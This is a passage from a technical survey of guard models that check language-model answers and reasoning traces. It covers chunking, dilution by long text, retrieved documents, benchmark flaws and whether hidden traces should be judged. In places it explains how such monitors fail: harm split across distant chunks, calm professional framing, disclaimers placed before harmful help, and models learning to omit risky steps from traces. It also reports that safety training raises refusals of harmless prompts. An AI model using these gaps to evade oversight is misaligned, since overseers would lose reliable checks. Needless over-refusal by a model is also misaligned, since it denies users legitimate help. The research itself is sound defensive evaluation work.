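| ReasoningShield's outputs, lengthened | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Prompts with many harmful examples | Unsafe recall | 73.6% | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| Requests buried in harmless text | Unsafe recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |

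Splitting reasoning outputs into chunks greatly helps guards that do badly on long text but does little for guards that already handle it well. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 went from 13.9 to 84.4 on the Qwen set, and its predecessor went from 16.5 to 78.4. These two guards accounted for about five sixths of the average improvement on both sets. Qwen3Guard-Gen, already at 79.7 and 83.6, gained nothing because it did best at those lengths when the text was left whole. PolyGuard lost one or two points.

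Choosing settings by length added little to *LongGuard*'s results. A single chunk setting for each guard, used at every length, raised the average over the five tests from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full procedure, which chooses settings by length, raised it to 83.6.

Checking text in chunks takes more compute than a single check, though far less than checking every prefix. The system processes the whole text once, then again in chunks, repeating the guard's instructions for each chunk. This used 1.4 times as many tokens as a single check at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768 words. Sharpening used less than 1.8 times as many at every length.

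### False alarms from chunks

False alarms are a bigger problem, and F1 doesn't reflect much of it because more than half of the texts in LongGuard's own test are unsafe. On that test, the chunking procedure raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, while sharpening raised it to 21.9%. The next table shows the results when guards check fixed-size chunks.

| Length of safe text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
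|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

As with repeated checks on a stream, the false alarm rate grows more slowly than it would if errors were independent, with each additional chunk adding only about 0.2% to 0.4% to the chance of a false alarm. But most of those chunks were Wikipedia text that a panel of guards had already cleared, which is about the easiest safe text to classify. A harmless reasoning trace about a medical or legal question would probably cause more false alarms. Even the rates in the table, 22% to 44% at the length of a typical long output, are far too high for a consumer product.

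Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results suggest one reason why checking text in small pieces causes errors. When Llama 3 classified sentences one at a time, it caught 89% of the hateful ones in one dataset but labeled 71% of all the sentences hateful, when only 38% were. When it classified them in longer lists, its estimate of the hateful share was much closer to the true one. Surrounding text seems to help a model calibrate how readily it flags sentences, and splitting text into chunks removes that context.

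A cascade would probably help here, with a second guard reading the flagged chunk together with the paragraphs around it, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

### Harm that no single chunk contains

Checking a text in separate chunks, as AWS's sample code does, misses harm that depends on distant parts of the text. For example, a guard that sees only the fourth page can't tell that a suggestion to pawn a parcel is harmful if only the first page mentions that the parcel is a neighbour's. LongGuard can't measure this problem because every unsafe passage in it was unsafe on its own.

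Overlapping the chunks helps a guard make sense of a sentence split between two chunks, but it doesn't help the guard connect statements several pages apart. NVIDIA's documentation page *output rail streaming* describes a toolkit that by default checks streamed output in chunks of 200 tokens, and carries some tokens over from the previous chunk.

An operator could add the user's question and a short summary of the preceding text to each chunk. Writing the summary would take another model call, and that model would have to predict which details will matter later. The LongGuard procedure instead runs the guard once on the whole text and also on the chunks. This may catch harm that is apparent only from the whole text, but dilution makes the guard less reliable on that whole-text pass.

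### Training on longer text

Chen and colleagues limited themselves to remedies that need no training. At ServiceNow, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) instead trained AprielGuard, an eight-billion-parameter guard, on data that includes texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They argue that some risks emerge only over a long document or conversation, which is a reason to have the guard read everything at once.

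One team tested a guard model on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports, long conversations and documents retrieved for a chatbot. About half contained harmful or manipulative material that the team had worked in at different depths. The guard caught 96% of the unsafe texts and flagged 1% of the safe ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it still raised almost no false alarms but caught only 78% of the unsafe texts.

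These results are much better than any guard's in LongGuard at similar lengths, and the inserted material was part of a coherent document, which is closer to real use. But the comparison is loose because the team built both the training data and the test, and ran no other guard on these texts. It also didn't train a version on short text alone, so how much the long examples helped is unknown. Google's probes for Gemini improved when trained on long text, at 22 times the cost. For a guard that reads text, training on long examples is probably worth the expense if whole-document judgement matters, and *AprielGuard* at least shows that a guard of ordinary size can do it.

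The drop from 96% to 78% fits a pattern. A guard that writes out its reasoning still starts from the same diluted reading of the text, so if it overlooks the unsafe passage, it will reason about the harmless remainder. GuardReasoner lost half of its recall in LongGuard. However, gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons and held up best, so something else about that model must explain its result, perhaps its size or how OpenAI trained it on long inputs.

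### Retrieved documents

Harmless text can change a guard's verdict even when the guard isn't judging that text. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If the operator passes this expanded prompt to the guard, the guard reads the documents too.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and had eight language models write answers. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, prompted to act as guards, then judged every question and answer twice, once with the passages and once without. Each answer was identical both times, so a perfectly consistent guard would give the same judgment both times.

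| | Judging the question | Judging the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64%, in a hand-checked sample of 150 |

Adding a single document caused most of the changes in the guards' verdicts, and adding up to ten caused few more. In LongGuard, by contrast, recall kept falling as filler accumulated, although ten short documents reach only the low end of the lengths LongGuard tested. The documents' relevance mattered somewhat. With random documents, the rate of changed verdicts on answers was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower for four of the five guards, but many verdicts still changed.

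When guards judged questions, retrieved documents mostly shifted their verdicts towards "safe", a bias that would produce the same errors as dilution. In another test by She and colleagues, on 1,569 harmless questions that look dangerous, only a third of the changed verdicts were mistakes, because the encyclopaedic text made overly strict guards less likely to flag the questions. Results for answers were more mixed, with nearly half of the changes the team checked by hand going from safe to unsafe. Retrieved documents therefore seem to make output filters erratic more than lenient.

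Two general fixes had little effect. Raising the reasoning effort of the larger gpt-oss model cut changed verdicts by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents modestly reduced changed verdicts on answers for all five. A simpler approach is to send the guard only the user's question and the answer, without the documents. The guard then can't tell whether an alarming sentence in the answer accurately quotes a source, but that seems acceptable for a general safety policy.

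### Filler and natural text

Unrelated filler is a poor imitation of a long response, because the sentences around an unsafe passage in a reasoning trace usually concern the same question. Chen and colleagues found that filler on a related topic raised recall by 1.7 to 4.5 points compared with random filler, so an on-topic trace may dilute the unsafe passage a little less. They also replaced the Wikipedia filler with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese text. Recall still fell between the shortest and longest texts, by 41, 35 and 33 points respectively, and splitting the text into chunks still helped.

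A trace also differs from filler in ways that no choice of filler can reproduce. Its unsafe content may be scattered hints rather than a single passage, and the model may propose something and later take it back. It is therefore unclear how much of the 50-point loss carries over to a trace that is naturally 4,500 words long. The padded reasoning outputs don't settle this, since each is a real response of ordinary length with Wikipedia text around it. The loss could be smaller because the whole trace shares a subject, or larger because the harm is less distinct.

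Evidence from naturally long responses is scarce and concerns a different failure, false alarms. *TRACE: Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing for Safer Language Generation* (2026) describes a streaming detector, not the benchmark of reasoning traces that is also called TRACE. The paper sorts real responses into five groups by length and compares the detector with Kelp, the activation probe. The detector had higher recall in 24 of 30 comparisons, so its advantage held across most lengths. The paper also warns that a low overall false positive rate can hide a cluster of false alarms on the longest responses. An operator who tests only with padded text, or reports only one average, would miss that cluster.

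## Why reasoning traces are hard to classify

Dilution partly explains why guards do worse on long output, and it applies to any long text. Reasoning traces also differ from answers because, when a request is risky, the model often discusses the danger at length before settling on a reply.

### What a trace contains

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, compared unsafe traces with unsafe answers from two standard datasets. Most of the answers were under 500 tokens, while many traces were longer and some passed 3,000. Six words that signal second thoughts ("wait", "maybe", "hmm", "however", "but" and "instead") were much more common in the traces. Training may partly explain these differences, because developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, which leaves the wording of the trace less constrained.

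The judging instructions in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which covers models that read images as well as text, warn that harmful content can be surrounded by a large amount of harmless content, and that a trace ending in a refusal may already have revealed harmful content.

Traces also contain harmless text that looks alarming. A model about to refuse a request for a forged document may first name the crime, the penalty and the people it would hurt. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak results of existing guards to this mixture of safe and unsafe content and innocent references to harmful topics.

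The same sentence can serve opposite purposes in different traces. Suppose a user asks how to ride the train without a ticket, and two traces both begin, "The user wants to avoid the fare. This is illegal." The first continues, "I'll suggest the discount pass instead." The second continues, "But they're probably just curious, so I'll list the stations without barriers." In the scheme Kakkar and colleagues use, "This is illegal" is Risk Acknowledgement in the first trace and Performative Safety, a disclaimer before harmful help, in the second.

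If two responses are identical up to the word "illegal", a token-level guard that has read only that far must give them the same score. A response-level guard can score them differently because it reads the rest.

The ambiguity matters more if the operator wants the guard to forecast harm than if the guard only has to detect its onset. "This is illegal" does no harm in either trace, so a guard that detects onset can let it pass and check the next sentence. A guard that forecasts harm, as StreamGuard does, has to predict which continuation will follow.

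### How far scores fall

Li and colleagues began with a pilot test of existing guards. They put questions from four safety datasets to four commercial models, then assembled 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces, about half of each unsafe. Three safety experts labelled every item. Li and colleagues published scores for six guards on the output of three of the models, and F1 was lower on traces than on answers in all 18 comparisons. The drop ranged from 0.2 to 35.2 points, with the largest for the first Llama Guard on Grok 3. Llama Guard 4 lost 22.3 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

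Two other comparisons suggest a milder problem. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had a small DeepSeek model answer 100 harmful prompts, split each response into trace and answer, and had five people label both parts. For the "Think" test set in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team ran BeaverTails prompts through reasoning models and labelled the output by hand. The closest comparison is the same guards' scores on ordinary BeaverTails responses. The table shows F1 on answers and then on traces, with the pilot figures averaged over the three models.

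| Guard | Li and colleagues, pilot | Yun and colleagues | Qwen, BeaverTails and Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.7 → 29.0 | 80.2 → 79.0 | 67.9 → 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.6 → 23.7 | Not tested | 68.6 → 59.3 |
| WildGuard | 62.2 → 42.5 | 80.1 → 74.9 | 84.4 → 71.4 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 40.9 → 31.0 | 60.0 → 63.1 | Not tested |

Guard models often score much lower on reasoning traces, but not always. WildGuard does worse on traces in all three tests, while Llama Guard 3 does worse in the pilot, about the same in the second test and better in the third. On Think, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v2 scored 77.9, PolyGuard 81.1 and Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B 84.0 in strict mode. Every older guard in the Qwen comparison except WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 scored within about four points of its BeaverTails result.

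Yun and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by 5 to 24 points for all six evaluators they tested. F1 fell less, probably because a larger share of the traces than of the answers was unsafe, and F1 rises with that share. The smallest drops could be due to chance, since there were only 100 responses.

### Three causes of the fall

Reasoning traces are hard to classify partly because label policies differ. Li and colleagues label traces as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. A trace is potentially harmful if it hints at a dangerous method without giving the details needed to carry it out, and their main tests count these traces as unsafe. A guard built on a more lenient policy will miss many of them even if it correctly identifies their content.

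A model's score on reasoning traces can change a lot when only its instructions change. On traces from open models, GPT-4o scored 76.0 with Llama Guard 3's instructions and 87.8 with instructions written for ReasoningShield's policy. The same switch lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 81.6 to 73.7, so matching the instructions to the policy doesn't always help.

In the Qwen team's experiments, adding the controversial label raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen's score on Think from 77.1 to 82.5 in strict mode, a larger gain than on any of the other six sets of English responses. This also suggests that reasoning traces contain an unusual amount of borderline text.

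Traces are also hard to classify because the surrounding text dilutes harmful passages. Li and colleagues cut 200 traces into 100-token windows, ran existing guards on each window and called a trace unsafe if the guard flagged any window. WildGuard's F1 rose from 63.9 to 85.3 and Llama Guard 4's from 50.7 to 76.7. Li and colleagues don't report false positive rates, which probably rose too. In ReasoningShield's training data, 55% of traces count as unsafe. On a test with that mix, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 71, not far below Llama Guard 4's score with windows.

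Guard scores on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the worst in the pilot, and length can't explain them. The 200 traces were short, with a median of 182 tokens, and even among those of up to 128 tokens, the existing guards caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Li and colleagues read the traces and found that Claude often presented a harmful request as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping the information that someone could misuse. Splitting text into chunks won't help guards detect harm disguised by a calm, professional tone.

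### Training a guard on traces

ReasoningShield is both a dataset and a pair of guards with one and three billion parameters. Its developers built it in four steps:

1. They collected 7,000 traces from four open reasoning models, with prompts from two safety datasets and a smaller number of ordinary harmless prompts.
2. Three language models judged each trace sentence by sentence, then gave it one of the three levels. On the pilot data, their majority vote agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time. Human experts settled the cases without a majority.
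3. About 4,000 traces on which all three models agreed went into ordinary fine-tuning. The guard learned to write a short analysis followed by a label.
4. The other 3,000 or so, on which the models split, went into preference training, the method GuardReasoner also uses.

With the same amount of data, the one-billion-parameter guard scored 86.3 on reasoning traces after fine-tuning and preference training, and 76.8 after fine-tuning alone. In GuardReasoner, preference training added less than a point.

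People labelled all 2,200 traces in the test set. The table lists traces from the four open models used in training separately from traces by commercial models that were not used in training.

| Guard | F1, open models | F1, commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3's instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o, ReasoningShield's instructions | 87.8 | 80.2 |
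| Qwen2.5 72B, ReasoningShield's instructions | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| ReasoningShield 1B | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| ReasoningShield 3B | 91.8 | 81.4 |

The paper's headline figure is 91.8, but the second column is a better guide for an operator whose generating model isn't one of those four. In that column, the three-billion-parameter guard scores about the same as a general model 24 times its size that follows the same policy, which is still a good result for a model that small.

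Comparing ReasoningShield with GuardReasoner helps show what training on reasoning traces contributed, because both guards use the same base models and similar two-stage training. On the test traces, the three-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged 80.0 and ReasoningShield 89.6. Part of that gap must come from the policy used to label the traces, since only ReasoningShield learned it.

The guard's errors cluster at the boundaries between harm levels. It correctly labelled 99% of harmful traces, 90% of safe ones and 82% of potentially harmful ones. Hedges such as "theoretically speaking" sometimes led it to label a risky trace safe, and it sometimes rated educational discussions of sensitive subjects as more harmful than they were.

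Li and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning for about 10,000 tokens. On these traces, the larger ReasoningShield guard still scored 89.7, while Llama Guard 4 scored 28.1. There is little other evidence on long traces that a model wrote itself, without pasted filler, and this test compared ReasoningShield only with Llama Guard 4.

Writing an analysis makes the guard slow. In its developers' test, the larger version averaged 262 tokens and 5.8 seconds per trace. The developers recommend faster serving software, but a guard like this suits a single check on a complete trace, or a second check on traces that a faster guard has flagged. The analysis can help reviewers, since human readers found that it identified real evidence of risk in 89% of 120 unsafe traces.

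### Labelling every sentence

Kakkar and colleagues took 1,018 traces from ReasoningShield's training data, all of them harmful or partly harmful, and labelled each of their 56,931 sentences by its role. The scheme has 16 behaviours in three groups:

- **Harmful** sentences disable the model's caution, justify compliance, carry out the task or conceal it. There are ten behaviours of this kind, including Performative Safety.
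- **Safety-preserving** sentences acknowledge a risk, suggest a safer alternative or refer to a law or rule.
- **Neutral** sentences ask what the user intends, weigh the ethics without deciding, or add nothing.

Eight people labelled 691 sentences, with fairly good agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset, using their labels as examples. Its input included the whole trace each time, which it needed to tell apart sentences like the two in the train example.

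Several kinds of detector did reasonably well when they only had to separate harmful sentences from the rest. Detectors that use the generating model's activations reached a macro F1 of 70 to 85 on that task, but only 25 to 50 when they had to classify all 16 behaviours. There, the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples in its prompt, reached 56, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset reached 64.

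Scores fall partly because choosing among 16 labels is harder than choosing between two. The detectors were also at a disadvantage because they saw each sentence alone, while the labels came from a model that had read the entire trace. Without context, no detector can tell Risk Acknowledgement from Performative Safety when the wording is the same. The scores are stronger evidence that sentence labels need context than that guards can't learn them.

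The two-way result is closer to what a moderation operator needs, but Kakkar and colleagues left safe traces out of the dataset behind it. The dataset has 2,919 sentences labelled Risk Acknowledgement, yet almost every trace in it went on to produce harmful content somewhere, so a guard shouldn't take a warning in the text as a sign that a refusal is coming. Without safe traces, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often such a sentence does precede a refusal.

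### Does harm build up gradually?

Researchers often describe harm in reasoning traces as accumulating. Yu and colleagues gave this as a reason to check whole sentences, and the abstract of *HarmThoughts* describes a sequence in which a model suppresses its refusal, rationalises helping, breaks the task down and then carries it out. If harm usually developed this way, a guard could watch for the early steps and act before anything dangerous appeared.

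Kakkar and colleagues searched 1,018 reasoning traces for the first sentence that carries out the harmful task, and found one in all but 12. In 70% of the traces that had one, the model went straight from neutral text into the task: the five sentences before it contained neither a safety remark nor any step that disabled caution or justified compliance.

The result covers only a five-sentence window, which is short for traces that average 56 sentences, so an earlier warning would go uncounted. Neutral sentences don't count as warnings either, although a long discussion of the user's intent might alert a careful reader. "Carrying out the task" also includes outlining it, so a trace that lists the stages of a fraud counts even if the first usable instruction comes twenty sentences later. Harm may therefore build up after the entry point, as an outline fills with detail, with little warning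 before it.

Evidence from models' hidden states suggests that the course of a trace is often set very early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state of the trace's first token, in four open reasoning models, to predict whether the final answer would refuse or comply. It reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is chance. A probe given only the first token's text did little better than chance.

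Researchers cut reasoning traces off partway and had the model finish the response several times from the same point. Once 20% of the trace was in place, the model almost always made the same choice between refusing and complying.

Between 15% and 34% of reasoning traces, depending on the model, contained at least one reversal, in which the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. These reversals seldom affected whether the model refused or complied. Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from the trace before each reversal and 100 from the trace after it, and in 71% to 92% of cases found no statistically significant difference. About three quarters of all reversals happened when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

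A sentence like "wait, this could hurt someone" in a reasoning trace is weak evidence about what the model will do next. A guard that reads only text has trouble with such sentences because they look like deliberation but usually don't determine what the model does.

To detect harm early, a guard reading the text therefore has to recognise the first harmful sentence itself, because suspicious sentences may not precede it. On reasoning output, Qwen3Guard-Stream missed the harm or flagged it more than 128 tokens late in a third of cases, and warning signs in the text are unlikely to close that gap.

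A guard that reads activations may be able to act sooner. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to predict from the prompt and the trace whether the final answer would be harmful. Language models that read the trace as text reached an AUROC between 66 and 88 out of 100 across seven reasoning models. Probes that took the strongest activation in the whole sequence averaged 92.5, while probes that read only the last token averaged 72.0. The last-token score varied so much from one token to the next that a single reading was of little use.

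But these probes predict the answer, and an operator who shows the trace also cares about harm in it. They also make too many mistakes to block responses on their own. The first-token probe classified between 76% and 88% of responses correctly when refusals and compliances counted equally. That is accurate enough to select responses for a slower guard to check closely.

### Should a guard judge a trace the user never sees?

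A guard has to judge a displayed trace like an answer, since the user reads both. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all providers of reasoning models exposed full traces to the public, and they named Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as examples. A provider can switch to showing a summary or nothing with any release. If the user sees only a summary, the guard's main job is to check that summary. If the trace is hidden, it is much less clear what the guard should do.

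Several training methods treat the trace and the answer alike. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with a safety-only reward that it gave only if Qwen3Guard classified both parts as safe. Yun and colleagues score the two parts separately, then give the whole response the lower score. The judge's rubric in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) is stricter and prohibits even internal reasoning from describing or analysing specific materials, steps or techniques that could be used in a harmful act.

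The best practical argument for this view is that an unsafe trace often leads to an unsafe answer. Yun and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT and used GPT-4o to judge each part of the response. The answer was unsafe in 67% of cases when the trace was unsafe, compared with 6% when the trace was safe. Flagging the trace would let an operator stop the model before it writes the answer. Hidden traces can also leak, for example when another AI agent takes the trace as input or a user persuades the model to repeat its reasoning.

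The other view is that a hidden trace harms nobody because nobody reads it, and that a model has to think about danger in order to refuse well. Judging hidden traces by the same standard as answers would also probably block many good responses, including proper refusals, because of the reasoning that led to them. In the same StrongREJECT test, 25.2% of all responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer, as did 15.0% in a second set of harmful prompts. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 85% of traces.

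Half of a trace's score under the SAVeR² rubric depends on identifying every key risk in the request, and the other half on never analysing the dangerous specifics. These aims can conflict because, for some requests, a model can hardly explain the risk without mentioning what creates it.

Training a model to reason more safely can also make it refuse more harmless prompts. Ri and colleagues tested six such methods. On Qwen3-8B, all six cut compliance with harmful prompts, from 87% to between 31% and 57%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to between 28% and 46%. Penalizing harmful traces may also teach a model to leave the risky steps out of the text without changing what it does. If a model can solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down, a verdict on the trace covers less of that reasoning.

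For a live product that hides its traces, it seems better by default to block based on the answer and use the trace only as a signal. A suspicious trace could trigger a stricter check of the answer, as a probe's score does in a cascade. Li and colleagues' three levels would allow a compromise in which a visible trace counts as unsafe if it is potentially harmful, and a hidden one only if it is harmful. They tested these two settings on answers, not traces. On WildGuard's test set, the lenient setting raised ReasoningShield's precision from 83.0% to 96.4% but lowered its recall from 88.0% to 72.0%.

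The answer still needs to be checked when the trace looks safe. Across seven models and two datasets, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that 3% to 12% of responses had a safe-looking trace but a harmful answer. Their probes caught about 40% of these cases at a false positive rate of 5%.

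## What the benchmarks can and cannot show

Most published scores for how well guard models moderate responses come from a few public datasets. The WildGuard paper assembled much of this set in June 2024, before reasoning models were in wide use, and later teams used the same settings. Artificial Analysis notes that the field still has no common standard for evaluating guard models.

The table uses counts and average lengths that Chen and colleagues compiled. The last column gives the F1 of a guard that flags every response. If a share u of the responses is unsafe, such a guard has precision u and recall 1, so its F1 is 2u/(1 + u).

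| Test set | Responses | Average length | Unsafe share | F1 if every response is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 60 words | 57.4% | 72.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 86 words | 52.3% | 68.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 116 words | 48.5% | 65.3 |
| XSTest | 446 | 139 words | 17.5% | 29.8 |
| HarmBench | 602 | 218 words | 45.4% | 62.4 |
| WildGuard test set | 1,709 | 272 words | 16.6% | 28.5 |
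| Qwen's reasoning outputs | 1,059 | 681 words | 53.7% | 69.9 |
| ReasoningShield's test set | 2,200 | 810 words | 28.5% | 44.4 |

The unsafe share for ReasoningShield's set excludes the 15.2% of responses labeled ambiguous. Counting those as unsafe would raise the share to 60.9%.

### Length

The first six sets contain ordinary answers, with average lengths of about 80 to 360 tokens. The responses Yu and colleagues used to measure SentGuard's delay average 160 tokens. The two sets of reasoning output are longer, averaging about 900 and 1,100 tokens, but a reasoning model can write many thousands.

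Nearly all the evidence on longer responses comes from text that researchers lengthened artificially, by adding filler or forcing a model to keep reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are mostly synthetic and call for safety data with long texts from real interactions.

Yu and colleagues designed the StreamSafe test set to cover both reasoning and answers. But they remove the markers that separate the two when they split responses into chunks, and they report one score for both. A guard that did well on answers but badly on reasoning could still get a good score.

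### Where the harm begins

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the Qwen team's timing test. They note that in 91% of the test's 813 responses, the first unsafe sentence is also the first sentence of the response. Only about 73 responses test whether a guard detects harm that starts later.

A guard that caught every response that was unsafe from the first sentence, and no others, would stop 91% of the responses on time, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.6% for StreamGuard. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of whether a guard can catch a trace that turns harmful at token 5,000.

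All 813 responses are unsafe, so a guard can't raise a false alarm on this test. Precision is always 100%, and StreamGuard's F1 of 97.5 follows directly from its recall of 95.1%. A guard that flagged every response at its second token would score 100 and count as on time in every case. Kavumba and colleagues also report false alarms on XSTest, where such a guard would do badly, but XSTest's safe responses are short.

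The 569 responses with reasoning traces are a better test because harm can start later in them. Even so, the 128-token delay the Qwen team used as its cutoff is about a seventh of the average length of its reasoning outputs. Discarding the responses on which annotators disagreed made the labels more reliable, but it probably removed many of the traces in which harm emerges gradually, which are the hardest for a guard to flag at the right point.

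### Policies that disagree

The Qwen team plotted precision and recall for several guards on the same datasets and found that no single level of strictness suited every dataset. WildGuard fits the Aegis prompts well but flags too much on the prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose guidelines are more permissive. The table shows the effect on F1.

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI's dataset | Average |
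|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 | 76.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, better mode for each dataset | 91.4 | 81.3 | 86.4 |

WildGuard has a higher average than Qwen's guard in either mode alone. In the published averages, Qwen's guard switches modes between datasets and beats WildGuard by more than five points. An evaluator could help WildGuard in the same way by choosing a separate threshold for each dataset, but the comparison uses only one setting for it.

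Switching modes is sometimes reasonable, since an operator who knows that a policy is strict would choose strict mode before seeing any results. The 91.4 on Aegis is a fair estimate for that operator. But the Qwen team chose the better-scoring mode on every dataset, even on the Aegis 2.0 responses, where a difference of 0.3 points is little evidence of how strict the policy is.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes another streaming guard, estimates that choosing thresholds separately for each benchmark inflates macro F1 by about three points. Its developers therefore use the same rule on every benchmark. But they chose the rule's two thresholds by searching for the best values on those benchmarks, so their scores are probably still a little high.

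The disagreement is larger for prompts than for responses. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label them unsafe. On responses, Qwen's two modes differ by at most about six points, so policy matters less for output filters, though it can still change which guard ranks first.

### One name, several datasets

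The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an F1 of 45.2 for Llama Guard 3 on SafeRLHF, while the paper by Yu and colleagues lists 88.7. The other guards that both teams tested show the same kind of gap on SafeRLHF, but their BeaverTails scores are nearly the same in both papers.

| Guard | SafeRLHF, Qwen team | SafeRLHF, Yu and colleagues | BeaverTails, Qwen team | BeaverTails, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
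| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 | 86.3 | 68.6 | 69.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 70.5 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 84.3 |

Scores on XSTest and WildGuard's test set also agree to within about two points, so the two teams must have run the guards in much the same way. The difference on SafeRLHF, which neither paper explains, must come from the data or its labels.

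The scores probably differ because the teams used different samples. Yu and colleagues say they used the full test split of each benchmark. *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents an Arabic moderation filter, also uses the full SafeRLHF test set of 16,422 prompt-response pairs, and seems to give WildGuard an F1 of 0.93 on it, close to Yu and colleagues' 0.923. The Qwen team says it generally followed WildGuard's settings, which may mean a smaller sample. *Granite Guardian* lists a version with 2,000 responses, half of them unsafe, and *HaloGuard 2.0* lists one with 5,978, of which 55.2% are unsafe.

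About half of the responses are unsafe in all three versions with published counts, so the share of unsafe responses can't explain a gap of more than 40 points. The Qwen team's version probably contains harder responses or was labeled differently. Running one guard on both versions and comparing the individual labels would show which.

SafeRLHF scores are not yet reliably comparable across papers. The gap between SentGuard's 92.5 and StreamGuard's 69.2 may not mean that SentGuard is better, because the two guards probably faced different tests. StreamGuard's developers list the Qwen team's scores beside their own. The choice of SafeRLHF score also affects averages. Replacing Yu and colleagues' score with the Qwen team's would lower WildGuard's average over Yu and colleagues' five benchmarks from 88.3 to 82.7 and Llama Guard 3's from 81.9 to 73.2. HarmBench has a similar but smaller problem,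 with 400 responses in *HaloGuard 2.0* and 602 in the table compiled by Chen and colleagues.

### Who supplied the labels

StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream were both trained on labels that depended on Qwen3Guard-Gen, so they may share its systematic errors. The shared label source doesn't bias the comparison between them, because people marked the unsafe sentences in the timing test. But the comparison mostly shows which method of turning Qwen3Guard-Gen's judgments into token-level training targets works better.

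StreamSafe has a more direct problem, because Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for some of the generation and evaluation in their project and also compared SentGuard against both models. The paper doesn't specify which steps the two models performed. The team recruited no outside annotators and checked only a subset of the labels by hand. They did separate the training and test conversations before cutting them into prefixes, so pieces of a test response can't appear in training. Every guard except Gemini scored above 90 on the complete StreamSafe responses, so the set does little to distinguish them.

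Chen and colleagues screened LongGuard's filler with guards they also tested. This removed any text that one of those guards would have flagged by itself, which inflates that guard's recall on safe text.

In HarmThoughts, people labeled only about 1.2% of the sentences and a model labeled the rest. Kakkar and colleagues report that agreement among the human annotators (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.74 in one group of four annotators and 0.80 in the other. They then checked that the model assigned the 16 labels in roughly the same proportions as people had. This is a weak check, since a model could get the proportions right while mislabeling many individual sentences.

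Model labels are popular because they cost so little. Labeling all 56,931 sentences cost $22.38.

### False alarms

Several respected guards score below the guard in the first table that flags everything. On Qwen's reasoning outputs, flagging everything gives an F1 of 69.9, while Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3 and the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 68.0. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 4 scored 68.6, compared with 72.9 for flagging everything.

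In Yu and colleagues' streaming test on BeaverTails, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.4% of safe responses, the lowest rate of any guard. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23.8%, although its F1 was about 16 points higher. When more than half the responses are unsafe, a guard can raise its F1 by flagging more freely. An operator whose traffic is almost all harmless might well prefer Llama Guard 4.

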